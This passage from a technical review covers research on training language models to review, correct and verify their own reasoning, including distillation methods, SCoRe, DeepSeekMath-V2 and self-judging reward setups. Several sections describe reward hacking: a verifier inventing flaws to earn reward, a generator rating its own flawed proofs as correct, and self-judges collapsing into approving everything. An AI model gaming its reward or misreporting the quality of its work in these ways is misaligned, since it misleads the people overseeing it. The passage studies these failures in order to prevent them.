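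Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also tested whether the content of the critiques matters. They trained three student models on the same 10,000 or so problems, drafts and refined answers, changing only the critiques. On AMC23, students averaged 31.7% when trained with relevant critiques, 26.7% with a fixed generic sentence, and 18.3% with real critiques of other problems. On the larger MATH-500 test, the scores were much closer, at 55.5%, 54.0% and 53.3%. The students were evidently using the critiques, since mismatched ones were worse than the generic sentence. In a separate test, training on an even mix of right and wrong drafts worked better than training on only right or only wrong ones.

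Part of the improvement came from longer answers. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 hard problems, the student went from solving one problem to five, but its average answer grew from 477 words to 2,110. It still needs only one call, but that call costs more. With 32 attempts at each problem, the student solved 36.7% of them at least once before training and 37.8% after. Much of the gain therefore resembles the sharpening described in the previous section, with the model more often finding solutions it could already reach.

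### Distilling the reviser into the writer

Critique-Guided Distillation trains the student on text the teacher wrote. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) instead trains the student on its own text, with a copy of the student as the teacher. Only the copy receives the privileged information *z*, such as a worked solution.

Let π be the student, π′ a frozen copy serving as teacher, and *y* an answer of T tokens that the student writes to problem *x*. In a slightly simplified version of the formula given by Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, training minimises the average over problems and answers of

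(1/T) Σₜ D( π′(· | x, z, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ).

Here D(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)) measures how far apart two lists of next-token probabilities are, and is zero when they agree. Suppose that at some point in its answer the student gives a plus sign a probability of 70% and a minus sign 30%. The teacher has been shown the solution, which subtracts at this point, and gives them 20% and 80%. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, in the hope that the student will learn to recognise from the problem alone when to subtract.

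A worked solution is expensive to obtain. He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, replace it with the student's own draft and one extra fact, whether the final answer was right. The model first has to learn how to revise:

1. The model writes a draft, and a program compares its final answer with the known one.
2. The program adds a sentence to the draft. If the draft was wrong, the sentence announces a fresh start. If it was right, the sentence announces a rephrasing.
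3. The model writes a revision, and the program keeps it only if it reaches the right answer.
4. The model trains on about 6,000 of these records. It learns to write a revision when given a draft and the added sentence, and also to write the whole sequence from the question alone.

The resulting model revises openly in its answers, often stopping to start again. In the second phase, it serves as the frozen teacher. The student writes one answer to each of 9,000 new questions. The teacher receives that answer and whether it was right, and supplies next-token probabilities at every position. On wrong answers, the teacher and student disagree mainly on a small share of the tokens. In one example, those tokens belonged to a faulty argument from symmetry, so the teacher had turned a single right-or-wrong verdict into detailed feedback on where the mistake was.

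He and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, and tested them on eight sets of mathematics and programming problems. Qwen's average rose from 49.8% to 57.6% after the first phase and 60.3% after the second. Olmo's rose from 41.1% to 50.3% and then 51.5%. For Qwen, the alternatives did less well:

- Training on the model's own correct answers reached 54.3%.
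- GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, reached 53.1%.
- Self-distillation from expert solutions reached 51.2%.
- Fine-tuning on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, reached 50.0%.

The methods that sample answers from the model had similar sampling budgets. Doubling GRPO's budget raised its average on the mathematics tests only from 51.7% to 52.3%, still below Self-Distillation Zero's 57.3%.

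The second phase also shortened the answers. On AIME 2024, the first phase raised Qwen's average answer length from about 3,700 tokens to 8,500 and its accuracy from 59.6% to 66.7%. The second phase cut the length to 3,500 tokens and raised accuracy to 68.3%. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me start over" became more common after the first phase and rarer after the second. This is better evidence that the model absorbed the review than the results for Critique-Guided Distillation, because the final model is more accurate than the original while writing slightly less. The second phase did little by itself, raising the average score only to 51.4% when applied to a model that had not learned to revise.

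This kind of training depends on knowing the right answers. In a separate experiment on arithmetic puzzles by He and colleagues, a model scored 63.0% after training on only its correct revisions. Training on all its revisions gave 52.9%, which was worse than the 55.2% from training on its correct first attempts. He and colleagues leave tasks without a checkable answer as an open problem.

### What the privileged information contributes

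If the teacher is the same model as the student and sees the same prompt, the two agree everywhere and the initial loss is zero. The teacher's prompt therefore has to differ, and the obvious addition is the solution. Several papers from the second half of 2026 question whether the training works because of the solution's content.

Zhang and colleagues point to a second difference between teacher and student. Many current models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and a direct mode, in which they don't. In the usual OPSD setup, the teacher has thinking switched on and the student has it off, so their prompts still differ when the solution is removed from the teacher's. Zhang and colleagues built a set of 5,319 mathematics problems, each with six versions of the privileged information, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace of about 4,900 tokens. They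 compared students trained with each version to students whose teacher saw no solution, and tested all the students with thinking on.

With Qwen3-1.7B, the teacher without a solution improved accuracy on held-out problems by 1.8 points, and a teacher shown the answer to a different problem improved it by 1.7. Showing the teacher the full reasoning trace gave 2.4 points, and showing it a polished solution gave 3.1. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no solution was the largest, but it was not statistically significant after correcting for testing six versions. With SmolLM3-3B, the full trace did add 2 points partway through training, but by the end all the students were worse than the model they started from.

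So for Qwen, more than half of the best gain required no solution. Zhang and colleagues think the training mostly improves the model's access to abilities it already has. The gains were largest on problems that the original model never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time with thinking on. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar point, calling such teachers "thinking switches" in the rest of its title.

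*On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) varies whether the solution comes from a large expert model or the student itself, and whether its final answer is right. As a control, it fine-tunes models directly on the same solutions. If the conclusion in its title holds widely, developers could use this kind of training without scarce labels for which solutions are correct, though they would still need labels to check whether the training had worked.

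These findings can be reconciled with the harm that irrelevant critiques did in Critique-Guided Distillation, because the two methods use the extra material differently. In Critique-Guided Distillation, the student was given the critique during training and learned to produce text that was supposed to follow from it. In OPSD, only the teacher receives the extra material, which affects training only by shifting the teacher's probabilities. The best material also seems to vary with the model. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) cites earlier work that found no universally best choice, although summaries of solutions worked better than the originals for a larger student.

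Most of these gains come from training on short, direct answers. When Zhang and colleagues had the students write long answers with thinking on during training, the gains turned into losses in both models, even with the same problems and solutions. They changed several things at once, including the share of each answer that the teacher scored, so the cause is unclear. The same pattern appeared when He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by self-distillation from worked solutions. With thinking on during training, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 73.5% to 63.7%. With thinking off, it barely changed, at 73.3%. They suspect that long reasoning contains false starts that are normal when exploring a problem, and that a teacher can't easily tell these from real errors. This is a serious limitation because the strongest current models reason at length.

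### Training on answers that pass repeated self-checks

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) train a model on solutions it has written and checked itself, without a teacher, known answers or revision. The model writes eight solutions to each question and checks each one in three ways. It looks for factual or logical errors, judges whether the solution is correct, and runs a cycle-consistency check, in which it tries to reconstruct the question from the solution and judges whether the result matches the original. It repeats each check five times, and a solution enters the training set only if all 15 verdicts are favourable. The model then trains on the accepted solutions in the ordinary way.

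Lee and Liang used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and about 53,000 mathematics, 26,000 science and 9,000 programming questions. The 4-billion-parameter model gained most overall, averaging 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. The paper's abstract gives 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3 because it adds the gains on two tests in each subject. The smallest model gained between 2.1 and 4.4 points on average, and got slightly worse on one of the science tests.

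The filter was essential in programming, where training on unfiltered solutions made the 4-billion-parameter model worse. In mathematics, the average gain fell from 8.4 points to 4.9 when all five checks tested only whether the solution was correct. Stricter checking didn't always help, because it left too little to train on when there were few solutions per question.

In this method, the model judges whether its own solutions are correct, and asking it repeatedly does not make its errors independent. Twelve AI checks passed the flawed Manin proof. Lee and Liang acknowledge that the method can reinforce systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning. The improvement on tests with known answers shows that the accepted solutions were good enough to learn from, but not that the checks would catch a mistake the model tends to repeat.

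### The first answer against the reviewed answer

For most of these methods, the main comparison is with other ways of training. The table below adds a comparison with review itself where the papers provide the data. A dash means the main results contain no such figure.

| Method, model and test | First answer before training | First answer after training | Review procedure used in training | Trained model plus review |
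|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Distillation Zero, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 59.6% | 68.3% | 71.7% | 73.6% |
| Self-Verified Distillation, Qwen3-4B, AIME 2026 | 59.3% | 69.3% | 68.0% | — |
| Self-Verified Distillation, Qwen3-8B, AIME 2026 | 62.0% | 64.7% | 67.7% | — |
| Critique-Guided Distillation, Llama 8B, five mathematics tests | 41.3% | 46.9% | — | — |

Self-Distillation Zero is the only one with a figure in every column. Its final model answered 68.3% of problems correctly at the first attempt, well above the 60.7% that the original model achieved even after revising. But the teacher, which was the model from the end of the first phase, reached 71.7% when it revised its own drafts, so the final model's first answers were still less accurate than the reviewed answers it learned from. Revising raised the final model's accuracy by 5.3 points, compared with only 1.1 points for the original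 model. The residual gain therefore grew during training, which made the model much better at revising as well as improving its first answers.

The 5.3-point gain needs careful interpretation because the reviser was told whether each draft was right, which nobody knows in ordinary use without an external check. A fresh attempt at only the wrong answers would also have raised the score, so some of the gain may reflect a second try more than any skill at revision. Revising also roughly doubled the tokens used, adding about 3,300 to a first answer of 3,500.

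Lee and Liang compared their trained models with the original models running the same checks at the time of use. For each problem, the original model wrote and checked up to eight solutions, using up to 168 calls, while the trained model used one. Across three model sizes and two mathematics competitions, the trained model did better in five of six comparisons. The margins were mostly small. For the 4-billion-parameter model they were 1.3 and 0.7 points, both less than the 3.3 points that a single AIME problem is worth. Matching the procedure with so few calls is still a strong result. A likely reason is that checking at the time of use can only choose among up to eight solutions to the problem at hand, while training can draw on accepted solutions to thousands of other problems.

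For Critique-Guided Distillation, the closest available comparison is with the teacher's own score. The Llama student averaged 46.9% on the five mathematics tests, and the teacher answering alone averaged 66.3%. If this teacher reviewed and rewrote the student's answers live, the results would probably be closer to the teacher's score than to the student's. A stronger mathematical teacher, which averaged 78.9%, raised the student's average only to 48.0%. Much of what these teachers could contribute as reviewers therefore did not transfer, at least to a student this small.

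Lee and Liang's main results also don't show what happens when the trained model runs the 168-call procedure itself. Lee and Liang describe training and checking at the time of use as complementary, which would mean that their gains at least partly add up. The worked example in the previous section suggests that the gain from checking could be small, because the verifier would be the same one used in training.

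## Experiments that train a model to check its own work

The previous section's experiments train a generator on the results of a review. Developers can instead train the generator to review its own work (*self-verification*), either while it writes or in a second pass over its draft.

### Asking a model to check itself

The simplest method needs no training. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and answer again using the review. Without outside feedback, the models' accuracy nearly always fell. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options often looked relevant to the question, and asking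 for a review seems to have led the model to switch answers.

Earlier papers had reported gains from the same kind of review. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that some had used the known answers to decide when to stop revising, which kept the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. With this method, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. Another paper had compared a debate among several copies of a model with too few independent answers. On the mathematics problems, a debate that used nine responses scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. In a third paper, which used a constrained writing task, the review prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When the researchers moved those instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and reviewing them lowered the score to 75.1%.

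Huang, Chen and colleagues also ask why a model that can correct its answer wouldn't give the right one to begin with. One possible reason, from the theory of sharpening, is that a model can sometimes recognise a good answer more easily than produce one. A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction could work with reliable outside feedback or large-scale fine-tuning.

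Newer models are better at correcting their work when simply asked to. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models and found gains on most tasks. The gains were largest on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, where a second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average. The strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, gained less, perhaps because it already corrects itself while reasoning. Its score on a set of hard open-ended reasoning questions rose from 80.9% to 82.3%. They did not compare the second pass with a majority vote, so some of the benefit may come from the extra computation.

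A second pass can also become harmful as the first answers improve. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the arithmetic. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)R − aH.

One 14-billion-parameter model in Zhang's study repaired 48.1% of its wrong answers (R) and spoiled 4.2% of its right ones (H), which raised its accuracy by 6.5 points from about 80%. At the same rates, a model that started at 95% would lose 1.6 points, because it would have few errors to repair and many right answers to spoil. Revision stops helping once starting accuracy reaches R/(R + H), here about 92%. Both rates would probably change as a model improved, but a reviewer of a strong generator clearly has to leave right answers alone. Among the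 29 open models that Zhang tested, always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions and in 10 of 28 on school mathematics.

### Training the second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, were among the first to train a model to improve its answers by rereading them. Before this training, their model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems on the first attempt and 41.4% after a prompt to fix any mistakes. The second attempt corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

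Fine-tuning the model on its own successful repairs did not help, because it kept changing right answers to wrong ones. When the researchers added examples in which both attempts were right, the model learned to change almost nothing. With a related method, the model got better at repairing mistakes in a fixed set of old drafts but worse at repairing the mistakes it now made. On-policy distillation is meant to solve this mismatch between the training text and the model's own text.

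Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt failed too. Both attempts improved, but the difference between them didn't grow. A model can earn the full reward in training by learning to repair its first answer, or by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. The models drifted towards repetition, which Kumar and colleagues call *behaviour collapse*. This collapse would be welcome to a developer who wants to drop the review, provided the first answer became as good as a repaired one.

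Their method, SCoRe, prevents the collapse in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt, while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. If α is 2, repairing a wrong answer earns 1 + 2 = 3 on the second attempt, repeating a right answer earns 1, and spoiling a right answer earns −2.

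The model trained with SCoRe scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second, and it changed only 1.4% of the answers from right to wrong. Kumar and colleagues also trained a version for the first attempt alone. It scored 61.8%, then fell to 59.4% when asked to review its work. Training for a direct answer therefore achieved nearly four-fifths of the improvement from the original model's 52.6% to 64.4%, with half as many calls to the model. The remaining 2.6 points amount to 13 problems on a 500-problem test. The second attempt mattered more in programming, where SCoRe's first attempts scored 52.4%, slightly below the original model's, and its second attempts scored 64.6%.

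### A verifier for proofs

SCoRe's reward comes from comparing a final answer with a known one. This doesn't work for proofs, which have no final answer to compare. Even when a problem has a numerical answer, a model can reach it through faulty reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learned first to check proofs and then to write them.

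They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model write solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a broadly sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. The verifier then learned to write an analysis of a proof's flaws, followed by a score. If the mathematicians' score is *s* and the verifier's is *s′*, the reward is

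F · (1 − |s′ − s|),

where F is 1 if the analysis follows the required format and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof that deserves 0 earns half the reward.

This reward has a loophole, because it depends only on the score. Faced with a bad proof, the verifier could describe a flaw that isn't there, give the proof a 0, and collect the full reward. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a *meta-verifier*, a model that reviews the review. Mathematicians scored the verifier's analyses on the same three-level scale, according to whether the flaws were real and justified the score. The meta-verifier learned to predict those scores. Its score *q* then became part of the verifier's reward:

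F · (1 − |s′ − s|) · q.

An analysis that reaches the right score by citing an invented flaw now receives little or no reward. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, whose judgements had also been used to train the verifier, so 0.96 may be too high.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

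Shao and colleagues next trained a generator, using the verifier's score for each proof as the reward. The generator could improve a proof when given the verifier's criticism. But when they asked it to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

They therefore changed what the generator had to produce. Each response now contained a proof and a self-assessment in the verifier's format. If *s* is now the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* the generator's own score, and *q* the quality of the self-assessment, the reward is

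F · [0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)q].

The table gives the reward when the format is right and *q* is 1. A mistaken self-assessment would usually have a lower *q*, so its reward would be lower than the table shows.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 (correct) | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (small errors) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 (small errors) | 1 | 0.50 |
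| 0 (fatal flaw) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets a reward of 0.24 for admitting a fatal flaw in its proof and nothing for denying it. A correct proof earns much more, so the best strategy is to find and fix the flaws before finishing. However, an honest assessment here means one that agrees with the verifier, so the generator gets the full reward for a flawed proof if both miss the flaw.

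### Labels without experts

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the verifier needs new examples to keep up. Having experts score every new proof would be slow. Shao and colleagues automated the work in three steps:

1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verification step runs several times, and a majority decides whether the flaw is real.
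3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score. If no analysis has found a real flaw, the proof gets a 1. In unclear cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

This saves effort because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human scoring entirely, and its scores agreed well with the experts' in quality checks.

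The 1s are less reliable because they only show that the verifier found nothing wrong. Repeating the check helps catch a flaw that the verifier sometimes notices, but not one that it always misses. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes another way to train a verifier without human scores. A model that can't reliably criticise an attempt unaided can often find the gaps when it also sees a reference solution, so the verifier learns to imitate criticisms made with that solution in view. This method still requires reference solutions.

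### The checks that DeepSeekMath-V2 still runs

The finished model writes and checks its own proofs, so training removed the separate verifier but not the review. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Shao and colleagues let the model revise its proof until it gave the proof a perfect score or had made eight attempts. Average proof quality rose substantially as they allowed more attempts. Some of this gain came from the extra space, because each attempt was limited to 128,000 tokens and the model often recognised flaws it had no room left to fix. The quality scores also came from DeepSeek's own verifier, which had helped to train the generator.

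For the hardest problems, the procedure was much larger. The model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, for a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight of its analyses, favouring those that reported flaws, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. The model repeated this for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passed all 64 of its checks.

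The stopping rule helps to explain why so much effort went into reducing invented flaws. Suppose that each analysis has an independent 5% chance of spotting a particular flaw. At least one of 64 analyses will then catch it 96% of the time. But if each analysis also has a 5% chance of inventing a flaw in a sound proof, only about 4% of sound proofs will pass all 64. If that chance falls to 1%, about 53% will pass. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a later verifier that uses a similar rule with eight checks. Its training also rewards agreement with experts about the flaws. On a held-out set, the verifier judged proofs more accurately than GPT-5.5.

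Human experts graded the results of the large search. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs, which helps a reader know which proofs to distrust.

### Training only the judge

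*DeepSeekMath-V2* trains one model to write and to check, and *FABSVer* (2026) describes such joint training as typical. One reason for it, given in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (Zhang, 2025), is that an outside verifier has not been trained on the kind of solutions a newly trained generator writes. But joint training makes it hard to tell how much writing and checking each contribute.

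Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained models to solve problems and to check their own solutions separately. They used three small Qwen2.5 models and a set of mathematics problems with known answers. They rewarded one version of each model for solving the problems and another only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Each batch had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that approved everything would do no better than chance.

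| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens per answer, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 |

On average over six tests, training a model only to judge made it about as good at solving problems as training it to solve them, and the largest model needed about a quarter of the tokens. The gap between the two methods was larger on some individual tests. On MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge scored 74.7%, compared with 70.9% for the one trained to solve. On the harder AIME 2025, the judge scored 11.7% and the solver 18.1%.

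The models trained to solve problems may also be a weak baseline. With majority voting, the smallest of them scored only 1 to 2 points higher than the untrained model on three tests, and it scored lower on a fourth.

Chen and colleagues think the answers became shorter because the models had learned when checking was worthwhile. To test this, they inserted errors into partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems and had models continue them. The model trained to judge recovered from the errors more often than the original model or the one trained to solve. This supports their explanation for the recoveries, but a model could also write shorter answers because its training never rewarded long ones.

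In the other direction, learning to solve problems did not reliably improve judging. Chen and colleagues had the models judge solutions written by a different model. Training to solve changed their judging accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest, while training to judge improved it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. The largest model reached almost the same accuracy with either kind of training, 68.8% and 69.5% respectively, so the advantage of training to judge may not carry over to the far larger models now in use.

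Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best, bringing the 7-billion-parameter model to 40.3%. Mixing them within each step gave 37.2%, which was worse than training the model only to solve problems.

Running the learned check still improved scores slightly. Combining a majority vote with the smallest judge's own verdicts raised its score from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on a set of olympiad problems. The untrained model's verdicts barely helped on these tests, and on another test they lowered its score by 3.6 points.

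### When the judge approves everything

In the training methods above, known answers or expert scores keep the judge accurate. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied what happens without them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". Another model turned each instruction into a checklist. A verifier answered yes or no for every item, and the reward was the share of yes answers.

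When Dash and colleagues also used the model being trained as the verifier, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check exactly. The verifier had come to answer yes to almost everything, a failure they call *always-yes collapse*.

The reason is visible in the quantity that training tries to increase. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response *y*, and ρ(y) the score that it gives that response as a judge. The average measured reward is

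Σ π(y) ρ(y).

This sum grows if the model writes more of the responses that deserve high scores, or if it raises its scores for whatever it already writes. Training the generator can't change ρ if the judge is separate, but if they share weights, the same update changes both π and ρ, and nothing in the reward favours real improvement over inflated scores. The problem is worse because the model is also likely to overrate the responses it writes most easily.

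Freezing the verifier stops the inflation but may leave the model with nothing to learn. When Dash and colleagues used an unchanging copy of the original model as the verifier, the trained model scored 73.8% after 200 steps, almost exactly its starting score. In terms of the earlier theory, the model's generation-verification gap on this task appears to have been about zero.

Their remedy keeps the shared weights and adds four safeguards:

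- The judge votes several times on each checklist item, which makes the reward less noisy.
- The model also trains as a judge on examples with known labels.
- Recent responses on which the votes clearly agree go back into the judge's training, so that it practises on the generator's current mistakes.
- A penalty applies to yes votes on responses that failed the checklist overall.

With the known labels, three votes and a strong penalty, the score reached 74.8%. A weaker penalty gave 75.6%, and adding the recent responses to that version gave 76.3%. Using eight votes instead of three raised the score to 77.0%. But these runs lasted only 100 steps, so it is unclear whether the safeguards would hold for the 400 steps over which the unprotected model collapsed. Larger separate judges raised the same starting model's score to between 84% and 85%, although those runs lasted 500 steps. The safeguards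 also require quality labels, which self-judging might have seemed to avoid.

A similar failure occurs in other training that relies on a model's own judgement. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) examines methods that reward a model without using known answers. These methods often help at first, but with prolonged training the self-assessed reward keeps rising while true accuracy falls. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem. More training problems made the collapse worse, so a developer can't count on a larger unlabelled dataset to prevent it.

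*DeepSeekMath-V2* is less exposed to this danger. Its generator starts each round as a copy of the verifier, but a separate verifier scores its output during training. That separate verifier learned from expert scores in the early rounds.

### Checks that only confirm

Models that have learned to check their work can also check too much. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the reasoning steps of four open models. Often a third or more of the steps were reflections on the model's own reasoning. In one model, Qwen3-8B, between 40% and 58% of the reflections rechecked an earlier result, and 85% to 95% of those rechecks confirmed it. Reflection was most frequent on the easier problems, where it was least likely to be needed.

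Since nine checks in ten change nothing, Long and colleagues tried removing checks from the reasoning of three models, with no further training. Whenever a small classifier detected the start of a recheck, a program inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no more checking. The reasoning became 11% to 13% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The few checks that caught errors were useful, and the model could not predict which ones they would be.

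To predict whether a new recheck was needed, the researchers collected 10,000 earlier rechecks and had GPT-5 label each one as necessary or unnecessary. At every new recheck, the program looked up the 30 most similar cases and suppressed the recheck only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. Average accuracy changed by +0.5, −0.9 and +0.6 points in the three models, and the reasoning was 8% to 9% shorter. This selective method saved at most 16.8%. The paper's abstract reports a saving of up to 20.3% with accuracy maintained, a figure that comes from suppressing every check on one test.

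So removing the needless checks left most of the reasoning in place. An earlier method that cuts more, by stopping the model as soon as it reaches a possible answer, shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 30% but lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points. Long and colleagues suspect that stopping this early also keeps the model from abandoning a failing approach and trying another.

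## Experiments that compare trained models with and without a separate check

In the Self-Distillation Zero experiment, the reviser was told whether each draft was right. A more realistic test is to train the generator and then add a verifier that has to find mistakes without that information.

### Training a generator inside the review loop

Chen Henry Wu and Aditi Raghunathan ran this kind of test in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. They started with the verifier, because untrained models are poor judges of their own solutions. For example, one problem defines a sequence that begins 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2,020, after which every term is the average of the previous 2,020 terms, and asks for the value the sequence approaches, rounded down. The open model Qwen3-8B averaged the first 2,020 terms, answered 1,010, and accepted this solution when it checked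 it. The correct answer is 1,347, because the larger starting terms stay in the running average longer and so count for more.

*Self-trained verification* relies on the fact that a model judges an attempt at a problem better when it can compare it with a reference solution. The teacher is a copy of the model with that solution in its prompt. The student is given only the problem and the attempt, writes a verdict and feedback, and learns from the teacher by on-policy distillation. A separate reward for correct verdicts helps keep the student's judgements accurate.

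The trained verifier rejected the answer of 1,010 on the grounds that the repeated averaging changes the limit. But its feedback wasn't always sound. On a problem about a slow watch, it criticised the solution for arriving at 140 hours, then gave 140 hours as the correct figure.

Wu and Raghunathan tested the verifier on about 300 mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B rarely or never solves. They called a problem "hard" if the model solved it in fewer than a fifth of 32 attempts, and "hardest" if it never did. The verifier either accepted a solution or sent it back with feedback, for up to 20 rounds. With an unchanged generator, accuracy on the hard problems was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On the hardest problems, accuracy roughly doubled to 5.5%. A trained verifier half the size reached 26.4% on the hard problems.

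Simpler kinds of training achieved much less. Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly, and fine-tuning on the teacher's written feedback didn't help. An imitation of DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier also had little effect, although it had to use GPT-5.2 in place of the original.

They then trained the generator, Qwen3-8B, with ordinary RLVR until it stopped improving, and continued its training inside the review loop with the verifier now frozen. The generator wrote a draft, the verifier criticised it, and the generator revised it. The reward depended only on whether the last revision was correct. This did not directly favour a good first draft, because the generator could rely on the verifier to catch its mistakes.

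First-draft accuracy with no verifier in use still rose, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same number of extra steps of ordinary RLVR brought no improvement. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that working with detailed feedback teaches the generator more general reasoning skills, but they don't test what those skills are.

### What review still adds after training

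The table combines the hard and hardest problems. It includes a generator trained by continuing from the first half of a reference solution, without any review.

| How the generator trained | First answer | After 20 rounds of review | Residual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR only | 23.7% | 30.4% | 6.7 points |
| Continuing from half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% | 9.4 points |
| In the review loop, checking its own drafts | 29.8% | 39.4% | 9.6 points |
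| In the review loop, with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% | 12.1 points |

The last generator's first answers scored 31.2%, slightly above the 30.4% that the RLVR-only generator reached after 20 rounds of review. In that sense, the training built the benefit of the old review into the first answer. But review also became more useful, adding 12.1 points instead of 6.7. Part of the increase may come from a better verifier, and part from the generator learning to use feedback. A developer who dropped review because the new first answers matched the old reviewed ones would lose more accuracy than review had originally added.

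Most of the improvement in first answers did not depend on reference solutions. In the third row of the table, the generator criticised its own drafts and was trained without reference solutions. Its first answers still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement, but it ended up 3.9 points behind after 20 rounds. The trained verifier therefore helped more in use than in training. Even this version needed known final answers for the reward, so it removes the need for worked solutions but not for quality labels.

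Some of the benefit of review could come from having more attempts, so Wu and Raghunathan compared each number of revisions with the same number of fresh attempts, from which the verifier chose one. Revision did better for the original generator and the one trained in the review loop, but fresh attempts did better for the RLVR-only generator. Wu and Raghunathan think this is because the RLVR-only generator had trained only for first answers and never learned to use feedback. A study that measures the value of review only by asking such a model to revise could therefore underestimate how useful a check is.

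They also measured how much the feedback adds beyond the verdict. They gave the generator perfectly accurate verdicts, at first with only a fixed sentence saying that the solution seemed wrong. Adding feedback from the untrained verifier raised final accuracy on the hard problems by 5.2 points, and feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

All generator training used one small model and one round of training in the loop. The model also usually failed the problems, which left a lot of room for review to help. The remaining gain from review would have to be smaller on tasks where first answers are already nearly perfect.

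### Checking by the same model or a different one

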